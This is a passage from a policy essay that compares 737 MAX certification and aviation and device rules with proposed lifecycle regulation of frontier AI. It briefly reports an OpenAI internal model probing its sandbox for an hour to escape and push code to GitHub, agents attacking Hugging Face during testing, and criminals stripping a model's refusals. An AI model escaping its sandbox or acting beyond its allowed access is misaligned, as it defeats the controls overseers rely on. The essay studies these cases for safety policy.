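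Airlines report separately from manufacturers, so the FAA can compare a manufacturer's reports with those from its customers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an airline groups its reports by 24-hour period and has a further 96 hours to send them. California's AI law does not place a similar reporting duty on AI developers' customers.

If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a rule that binds everyone who operates the aircraft. The directive may require an inspection, a repair, a new procedure for pilots or an end to flights. If the FAA decides the design itself has to change, the maker must submit a correction for approval and make the details available to all operators.

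Much of the rest of the system is meant to find problems before anyone is hurt. Airlines must have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying hazards, deciding what to do about them, and checking whether the measures worked. In 2024 the FAA extended this duty to the main aircraft makers, with full compliance due in 2027.

Pilots, mechanics and controllers can also report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has run a reporting system for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. The system works partly because NASA can't punish anyone. It gives people a reason to report near misses that a regulator would otherwise seldom hear about.

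### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing type certificate. The aircraft was the 12th derivative of a model first certified in 1967, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep the MAX similar to the older 737. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Boeing also obtained an exception from newer standards for cockpit alerts by arguing that meeting them would be impractical.

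The MAX's larger engines were mounted further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large, MCAS pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

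The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so a false sensor reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

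Boeing classified a false MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within about four seconds. Engineers classify a failure by its worst likely result, and the worse the result, the rarer the failure must be. The usual limits are about one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and one in a billion for a "catastrophic" one.

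That classification, which rested on an optimistic assumption about pilots, let Boeing connect MCAS to only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that depends on that sensor alone just meets the limit for a major failure but misses the catastrophic limit by a factor of 10,000. The chance that two independent sensors both give false readings in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10, which is within the catastrophic limit.

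There was evidence against the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had tested how pilots handled the stabiliser's movement but hadn't simulated a faulty sensor, which would also have set off other alarms.

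#### What the FAA knew

Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modest addition to an existing system. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing didn't submit certification documents detailing the 2016 expansion. The FAA's test pilots knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

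In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud, and prosecutors did not charge the other.

Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. This arrangement is normal, since the agency could never staff every project itself, but it divides those employees' loyalty between Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the House investigation identified "conflicted representation" as one of the main causes of the failure.

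#### The crashes and the grounding

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the stabiliser's movement or how the crew had stopped it.

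The aircraft took off again the next morning with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A duty to report to the FAA within 24 hours could hardly have prevented the crash, though a fuller log entry might have.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It set out how pilots should deal with a runaway stabiliser but didn't mention MCAS. The following month the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

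Boeing hadn't finished that software when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off. A sensor had failed again and MCAS had activated four times. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total from both crashes to 346. China grounded its fleet the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after most of the world had done so. It allowed flights again only in November 2020, once Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each event.

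Some people blamed the airlines, and the House investigators found allegations of poor maintenance at both. These problems mattered in the Lion Air case, but the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical faults before its last flight, and three of the four pilots in the two crashes had thousands of hours on the 737. Airliners also have to be safe with ordinary maintenance and crews.

#### Old assessments and the maker's judgement

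The rules failed, and Boeing was not candid with the FAA. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification followed the rules, and the committee argued that a "compliant airplane" that crashes twice in five months proves the regulatory system is flawed. The committee was only partly right. A regulator that lacks key information can't judge whether a design complies, so better rules would have helped less without better information.

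The FAA relied too much on an assessment of MCAS that was only a few years old but described a weaker version of the system. The 1967 certificate wasn't itself the problem, because MCAS was new. Boeing's engineers treated the expansion of MCAS as a refinement of a system they had already assessed, and the company had a commercial reason to make the change look small. An AI developer is in a similar position when it decides whether an update makes a model "substantially modified". It knows the most about the update, but it also bears the burden if the answer is yes.

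Section 21.101 already treats a change as significant if it invalidates the assumptions behind the certification. That test works only if someone checks the assumptions. In the NTSB's announcement of its findings, chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main changes for large airliners include:

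- Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can control the aircraft without a pilot's command, and must report later changes to it.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it lets a maker's staff approve critical new features.
- The FAA must write rules, as appropriate, under which a maker updates its safety assessment after each further significant change.
- Employees of aircraft makers get stronger whistleblower protection.

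The duty to update safety assessments addresses the MCAS failure most directly, although it still depends on the FAA knowing that a change is significant. The act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying airliners without modern cockpit alerts. But the pressure to keep a derivative like its predecessors continued after the crashes. Two further versions of the MAX weren't certified in time, and Congress exempted them in December 2022 on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

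### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators now have to decide how to certify software that engineers train rather than write. The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which doesn't change once it is in use, from "learning" AI, which does.

The FAA plans to assess learned AI as part of the aircraft's design. A company may use flight data to train a better version, but it must assure the safety of each new version before use. The agency accepts that this limits how often companies can update their systems, and it wants checks to be proportionate. Nobody could check every version of learning AI, which keeps changing during use, so a company would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA considers this a research problem and suggests that such systems might need continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

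Under this distinction, GPT-5.6 Sol would be learned AI, because OpenAI trained the July and August versions before release. The August version would have needed its own safety case. An agent with fixed weights that saves notes and uses them in later tasks is harder to classify, because its behaviour could change in use.

Learned AI doesn't fit aviation's usual methods, because engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for the individual weights in a neural network. In research for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) instead built a safety case around "overarching properties". One of these is that any part of a system that isn't needed for its intended function must cause no unacceptable harm. This requirement would suit general-purpose AI better than the FDA's focus on intended use.

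The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed stricter rules that would not let certified systems keep learning during operation, the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Companies would have to train updates offline, introduce them through a controlled and documented process, and monitor the results in service. EASA published the proposal on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the EU AI Act to aviation, according to a September 2026 EASA paper.

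Under its March 2024 guidance for machine learning, EASA would at first accept no trained components at the two highest levels of safety criticality, which cover failures with catastrophic or hazardous results. The guidance also provides for systems to record data for monitoring and accident investigations. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new edition that also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

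Early uses of AI in aircraft are modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway overrun warnings to come first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. A pilot can ignore a bad warning, so regulators can gain experience before they trust such software with the controls. AI developers have done nearly the opposite by giving one general-purpose model to millions of people for almost any task.

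### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aviation learns from accidents through investigators who are independent of the regulator. The NTSB told the Senate that it neither sets operating standards nor certifies anyone, which leaves it free to criticise the FAA. It published seven recommendations on the MAX while the aircraft was still grounded. Investigators can also examine flight recorders and wreckage. AI has no comparable body with a right to the evidence. METR sees internal models only when companies agree, and California's Attorney General is investigating OpenAI while suing it, which gives the company reason to say little. An AI failure may also leave no obvious trace, unlike an airliner crash.

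Aircraft obey well-understood physics, so engineers can calculate risks that they could never measure. To show by testing alone that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, a maker would need about three billion hours without one, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight (by the same approximation used for Fibresolve). Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of individual parts. Nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model, and two copies of the same model aren't independent in the way that two sensors can be. But the MAX calculation was wrong about human behaviour, which physics doesn't predict, so aviation's advantage is smaller for software that people have to supervise.

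Airliner manufacturing and frontier AI are both concentrated industries. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and a dozen or so companies build most frontier models. A regulator in either industry can know every major company well, but it can also become dependent on them. The industries differ more in how many people modify their products than in how many companies build them. Altering an airliner requires expensive equipment and an approval, while anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model.

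The power to ground a fleet also transfers only partly to AI. Regulators can enforce a grounding because airliners are large, registered and hard to fly in secret. A government could order a developer to switch off a hosted model, and the European Commission can already order a recall, but neither order would reach copies of open weights. Regulators also have to use the power in time. The FAA did not ground the MAX after the first crash, even though its own analysis predicted more.

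Correcting a hosted model is much easier than correcting an aircraft. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, while the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. Approvals as slow as aviation's would be a serious drawback for emergency fixes to AI. But being able to update a model so quickly also lets a developer give hundreds of millions of people a faulty update before anyone outside the company has examined it, which no aircraft maker can do.

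## AI rules that do not depend on release alone, compared on one example

Device and aviation law impose duties at many points in a product's life. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to do the same for frontier models. To compare them, suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU Code trains a model called Alder, using more than 10^26 operations.

- **Day 0:** training ends.
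- **Day 10:** staff begin using Alder for coding and AI research.
- **Day 60:** business partners in the United States and Europe get access for their own work.
- **Day 90:** Alder opens to the public as a chatbot.
- **Day 120:** the developer connects it to tools that run code and operate a web browser.
- **Day 150:** more post-training makes it better at several things, including hacking.
- **Day 200:** the developer publishes the weights of the retrained version.
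- **Day 210:** criminals train away the refusals in a downloaded copy and use it to break into a hospital's network. A patient dies.

The last two columns of the table describe imaginary AI laws modelled on the FDA's and FAA's rules.

| Day | SB 53 | EU Code | Device-style rule | Aviation-style rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing specific to Alder | quick tests at trigger points the company chose | nothing | permit for testing, with operating limits |
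| 10 | no report, but a later confidential summary of any assessment of internal risk | company must find the risks acceptable before use; other duties disputed | nothing | use only within the permit's limits |
| 60 | transparency report | full assessment and Model Report | regulator's clearance before supply | approval of the design |
| 90 | nothing new | update if use changes materially | new application if the first covered only partners | nothing new if the service matches the approved design |
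| 120 | new report only if the tools count as a substantial modification | new assessment first, if the tools undermine the case for accepting the risks | new application, unless a change plan covers the tools | approval of the change |
| 150 | new report if the developer's criteria are met | same test as on day 120 | release under the plan if Alder meets the pass marks, otherwise a new application | approval, or a new certificate for a very large change |
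| 200 | probably nothing new | probably an updated assessment | new application | in theory, a certificate for every copy |
| 210 | probably no report | first report within 5 days for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death | report within 30 days | report within 24 hours of confirming a failure, then orders to all operators |

The only release duty that SB 53 certainly imposes falls on day 60. The law probably doesn't cover the hospital attack, because one death is far below its threshold for catastrophic harm and nobody stole the weights.

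The Code requires much more after the attack. The text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces requires the company to report again at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and to submit a final report within 60 days after that. The Code's six-month refresh would come too late to prevent the attack. It would be due around day 243, six months after day 60, and an updated Model Report on day 150 would move it to about day 333.

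The device-style rule is strict about sales but doesn't cover staff use on day 10. The aviation-style rule covers that use, but it would be almost impossible to enforce once strangers had downloaded Alder.

### Tests during training

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for earlier testing of dangerous capabilities and better forecasts of a model's abilities before training starts. Alder's developer could test the model when training reaches set amounts of computing power and again after post-training, so that staff would know about its hacking ability before day 10.

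The July attack on Hugging Face supports this approach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. But an earlier test would have helped only if it had checked for the right behaviour and run in a secure environment.

A developer could game milestones by testing Alder before the post-training that brings out its abilities, or by setting the milestones far apart, which the Code's trigger points allow. Early tests could also mislead an honest developer, though less severely, because a low score from a half-trained model is weak evidence about the finished one. To check the results, a regulator would need records of computing power and the saved checkpoints, so that it could repeat a test.

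Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has begun doing this with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An inspector with a legal right to stay would be in a stronger position than an evaluator who is there at the company's invitation.

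### Reports on a fixed schedule

Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, are the most developed example of scheduled reporting. Under Anthropic's policy, the reports cover every public model, plus internal models that the company considers significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, these internal models include any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A report on Alder's internal use could therefore appear before any customer had access.

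The report could also appear very late. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Alder's developer followed the same policy, it could choose day 9 as the coverage date, publish on day 39, and publish the next report as late as day 222, after the hospital attack. The policy requires a separate analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the 30 days start only when the company determines that the model poses such risks. The policy also requires an analysis for some public launches.

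The first two reports suggest that the schedule is still worth having. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published original and updated versions of the review in May, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines the update anticipated. A launch document seldom gets such a detailed challenge from someone who has seen confidential evidence. But the review came more than two months after the report, and in that time Alder could have gone from use by staff to use by partners.

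Anthropic published its second report in August. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". It also disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a safety classifier. Anthropic had apparently missed the gap in its February report too, so scheduled reports don't guarantee that a company finds problems quickly. But they give it a regular reason to recheck safeguards it approved long ago, and a place to disclose any problems it finds.

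Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was sceptical of these reports at first. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. He cautions that readers have to presume the company isn't leaving out the worst, which is true of any such report.

Outside review can reduce the need to trust the developer. Under its policy, Anthropic gives reviewers a nearly unredacted report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. A full review is required when a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report omits too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review of all or part of any report,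 though that review may be private. The company chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes stronger rules for the whole industry that would make regular risk reports and independent evaluation legal duties. The Decoder reports that the proposal calls for a risk report at least every six months and for a system that rates and assigns evaluators, so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. An official could easily check a report's date, but would need the unredacted evidence to check its content.

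### A waiting period before internal use

The proposal most directly aimed at day 10 is a minimum test period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the developer can't test one checkpoint and secretly use another.

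The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers could keep training a checkpoint while they waited. annawang rejects a ban on further training partly because it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

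If Alder's developer filed the hash on day 0, a 10-day wait wouldn't delay staff use. A 60-day wait would delay it by 50 days, and a 90-day wait by 80 days. On a literal reading, the retrained version would have to wait too, because every checkpoint in a covered family has its own hash.

Anthropic is trying a narrower version. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The restriction covers only that research, so Alder's staff could still use the model for other work on day 10.

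Anthropic's chief executive wants legislation to include a speed limit of this kind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists it among five principles, along with risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators and slower development at the frontier. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. They tested the idea in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

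This is a good objection to waiting periods meant to slow AI down, but it matters less if the purpose is to find faults before staff rely on a model. The length of the wait should then depend on how long the tests take. Anthropic's 14 days include ten business days, half the number suitable for most risks under the EU Code. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the longest documented access for outside testers among recent models was METR's four weeks with GPT-5, about three of which it spent on active evaluation.

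The proposal also leaves a loophole by allowing safety testing during the wait, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A waiting period therefore needs separate rules on how securely companies run their tests. A company could also describe ordinary engineering as testing, or claim that its model wasn't capable enough to be covered. annawang would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed this, but hasn't decided what the penalty should be. An auditor would need access to usage logs as well as hashes, because a hash of the weights can't show what staff did with them.

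Other proposals would make internal research use depend on public release. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for research and development. Alder's staff would have to wait until day 90 to use the model for that work. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project's notes, also favors releasing a model publicly before it does AI research, at least if the model is close to automating that research. It warns that rules which delay only the public launch widen the gap between what a company has and what everyone else knows about.

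This would be simple to state and give outsiders a date to check. But it could encourage a company to rush out a model it mainly wanted for its own research, and criminals would get access as early as safety researchers. The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term. A waiting period seems the better first step, because it allows testing before anyone relies on the model.

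### Change plans and safety cases

A change plan would be most useful on days 120 and 150. Before day 60, Alder's developer could submit a plan to add code-running tools and retrain the model every month. The plan might allow each new version to score at most 5 points above the assessed version on an agreed hacking test. If the day 150 version scored 4 points higher, the developer could release it immediately. If it scored 8 points higher, it would need a new assessment, even if the developer considered the change minor.

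Under a release trigger, the developer decides whether such a change matters after it knows the result, whereas a plan makes it decide beforehand. The developer might still ask for generous limits, or train each version to do well on the agreed test. A regulator could guard against this by keeping some test questions secret and seeing the results of every update, including those that passed. A plan would also delay useful changes that the developer hadn't foreseen.

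A safety case handles unforeseen changes better. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic recommends this approach for the industry, with developers giving strong arguments about each major risk instead of fixed test scores. The company admits that developers may disagree about what counts as good evidence.

Suppose Alder's safety case relies on the developer being able to see misuse and close the accounts responsible. Publishing the weights on day 200 makes that argument false, even though the model is unchanged. A developer required to keep its safety case up to date would have to find a new argument before publication or keep the weights private. SB 53 probably requires nothing on that day, so the duty to update is a major advantage.

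A skilled writer can make a weak safety case look convincing. METR's objection to Anthropic's February report shows that outsiders who see the evidence sometimes reject the argument. A regulator needs experts who can judge the evidence in this way, and they are expensive. It also needs proof that the safety case describes the system in use. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm this. Tang compares AI with operating systems, whose makers increasingly let others verify each component by its hash. A similar record for Alder would have to cover the system prompt, tools and filters as well as the weights.

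### Monitoring and powers to withdraw a model

Monitoring can find problems that tests miss. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, so that it could submit code to GitHub. Earlier models had given up. Internal use exposed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited use. A monitoring duty that began only at release would have started too late for this case.

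According to the EU Code's preamble, companies need to keep track of relevant information before they know an incident has happened, because they may otherwise lose or overwrite important records. Storage costs money, and reading users' conversations raises privacy problems. A company that wants to avoid bad news can delete its logs quickly or search them only for obvious abuse. A regulator should therefore set a minimum retention period and be able to run its own searches, with privacy safeguards.

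After day 200, Alder's developer could watch public forums and examine malware, but its logs would not record anyone running the model on their own computer.

Powers to restrict or withdraw a model have the same weakness. Under the Code, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall its model as necessary if the risks are unacceptable or it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be. A government order could make a reluctant company act. On day 199 an order could keep Alder's weights private, but on day 210, when the weights were already public, it could only switch off the hosted service. A developer that expected an order might publish the weights first, so a regulator would need the power to block publication while it examined the evidence.

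Amodei has also suggested letting a federal AI standards centre decide when to require a pause. According to Johnson, Amodei would rather block the training and deployment of new models that lack adequate safeguards than limit the computing power used for AI research. Blocking these models gives companies a reason to develop safeguards faster. It also gives officials considerable power over a company's business, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June when the government intervened without a published standard. The law should therefore specify what evidence officials need, how long an order lasts and how a company can appeal.

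### The defence of the release trigger

Continuous duties can easily become paperwork. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. If a dozen developers each published two reports of that length a year, officials would have to read almost 4,500 pages. California's law doesn't assign anyone to read even the current transparency reports. A launch report is more likely to attract attention because journalists and customers are already looking at the model. Longer reports are worth requiring only if the government also hires people to examine them.

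Supporters of the release trigger can also argue that it makes responsibility clear. Someone has to approve a launch, and the public can ask why they did. If Alder changes every week under a general duty to manage risk, a dangerous version may reach users without any executive having decided that it was safe. Lawmakers can prevent this, but only by writing explicit rules. The Code suggests that the executive who supports and monitors risk management be separate from those who run research or products. Anthropic requires its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each Risk Report.

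The competitive disadvantage of delay is a weaker defence of regulating only launches. Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down can put them at such a disadvantage. In its policy, Anthropic says it can't commit alone to everything it recommends for the industry, because less careful rivals could overtake it. These are reasons to apply a rule to every large developer.

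The most serious objection is that new duties could make models less safe by discouraging repairs. If every fix requires weeks of tests, a company may leave a fault in place until the next major version. It may also stop looking for faults, because finding one creates work. A release trigger can also discourage repairs to some extent, since a large repair could count as a substantial modification, but a strict approval system would discourage them much more.

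### An exception for urgent fixes

Existing rules make some allowance for repairs. For example, the FDA exempts software changes that only improve cybersecurity. Under the EU Code, a fix that only reduces risk shouldn't undermine the company's reasons for accepting that risk, so the company shouldn't need a new assessment before making it.

Retraining is harder to classify, because a fix for one fault can change other behaviour. If the retraining materially weakens the case for the model's safety, the Code requires the full assessment before release. The Code's 15-business-day extension only lets the company deliver the report late, so the company must still complete the assessment before release.

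annawang proposes an emergency exception to the waiting period. The auditor could authorise the early use of one named checkpoint to respond to a specific incident, such as a patched model that could counter a harmful one. A standards body or legislature would later confirm or revoke the permission. Prior approval makes sense for a powerful model that nobody has finished testing. It would work less well for a public chatbot that needs a repair at once, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

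For models already in public use, a better exception would let the developer act first and answer for it afterwards:

1. The developer may restore a previously assessed version or strengthen a safeguard immediately. It may not add tools or deliberately increase the model's abilities under this exception.
2. Within 24 hours, it tells the regulator what went wrong and what it changed, and files a hash of any new weights.
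3. It completes the missing tests within 15 business days.
4. If the tests go badly, the regulator decides whether to keep the fix, restore an older version or suspend the service.

The regulator needs a choice at the last step because automatically removing a bad fix could bring back a worse fault. If Alder's developer tightened its filters and retrained the hosted model on day 212, the tests would be due around day 233. The fix would protect the hosted service but wouldn't affect the copy the criminals had used.

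A company might try to pass off a product upgrade as an emergency repair. The regulator could compare the abilities of the old and new versions and publish a list of every use of the exception, with sensitive details removed. It could also refuse further emergency releases to a developer that repeatedly missed the testing deadline, but still let it restore an assessed version or switch the model off.
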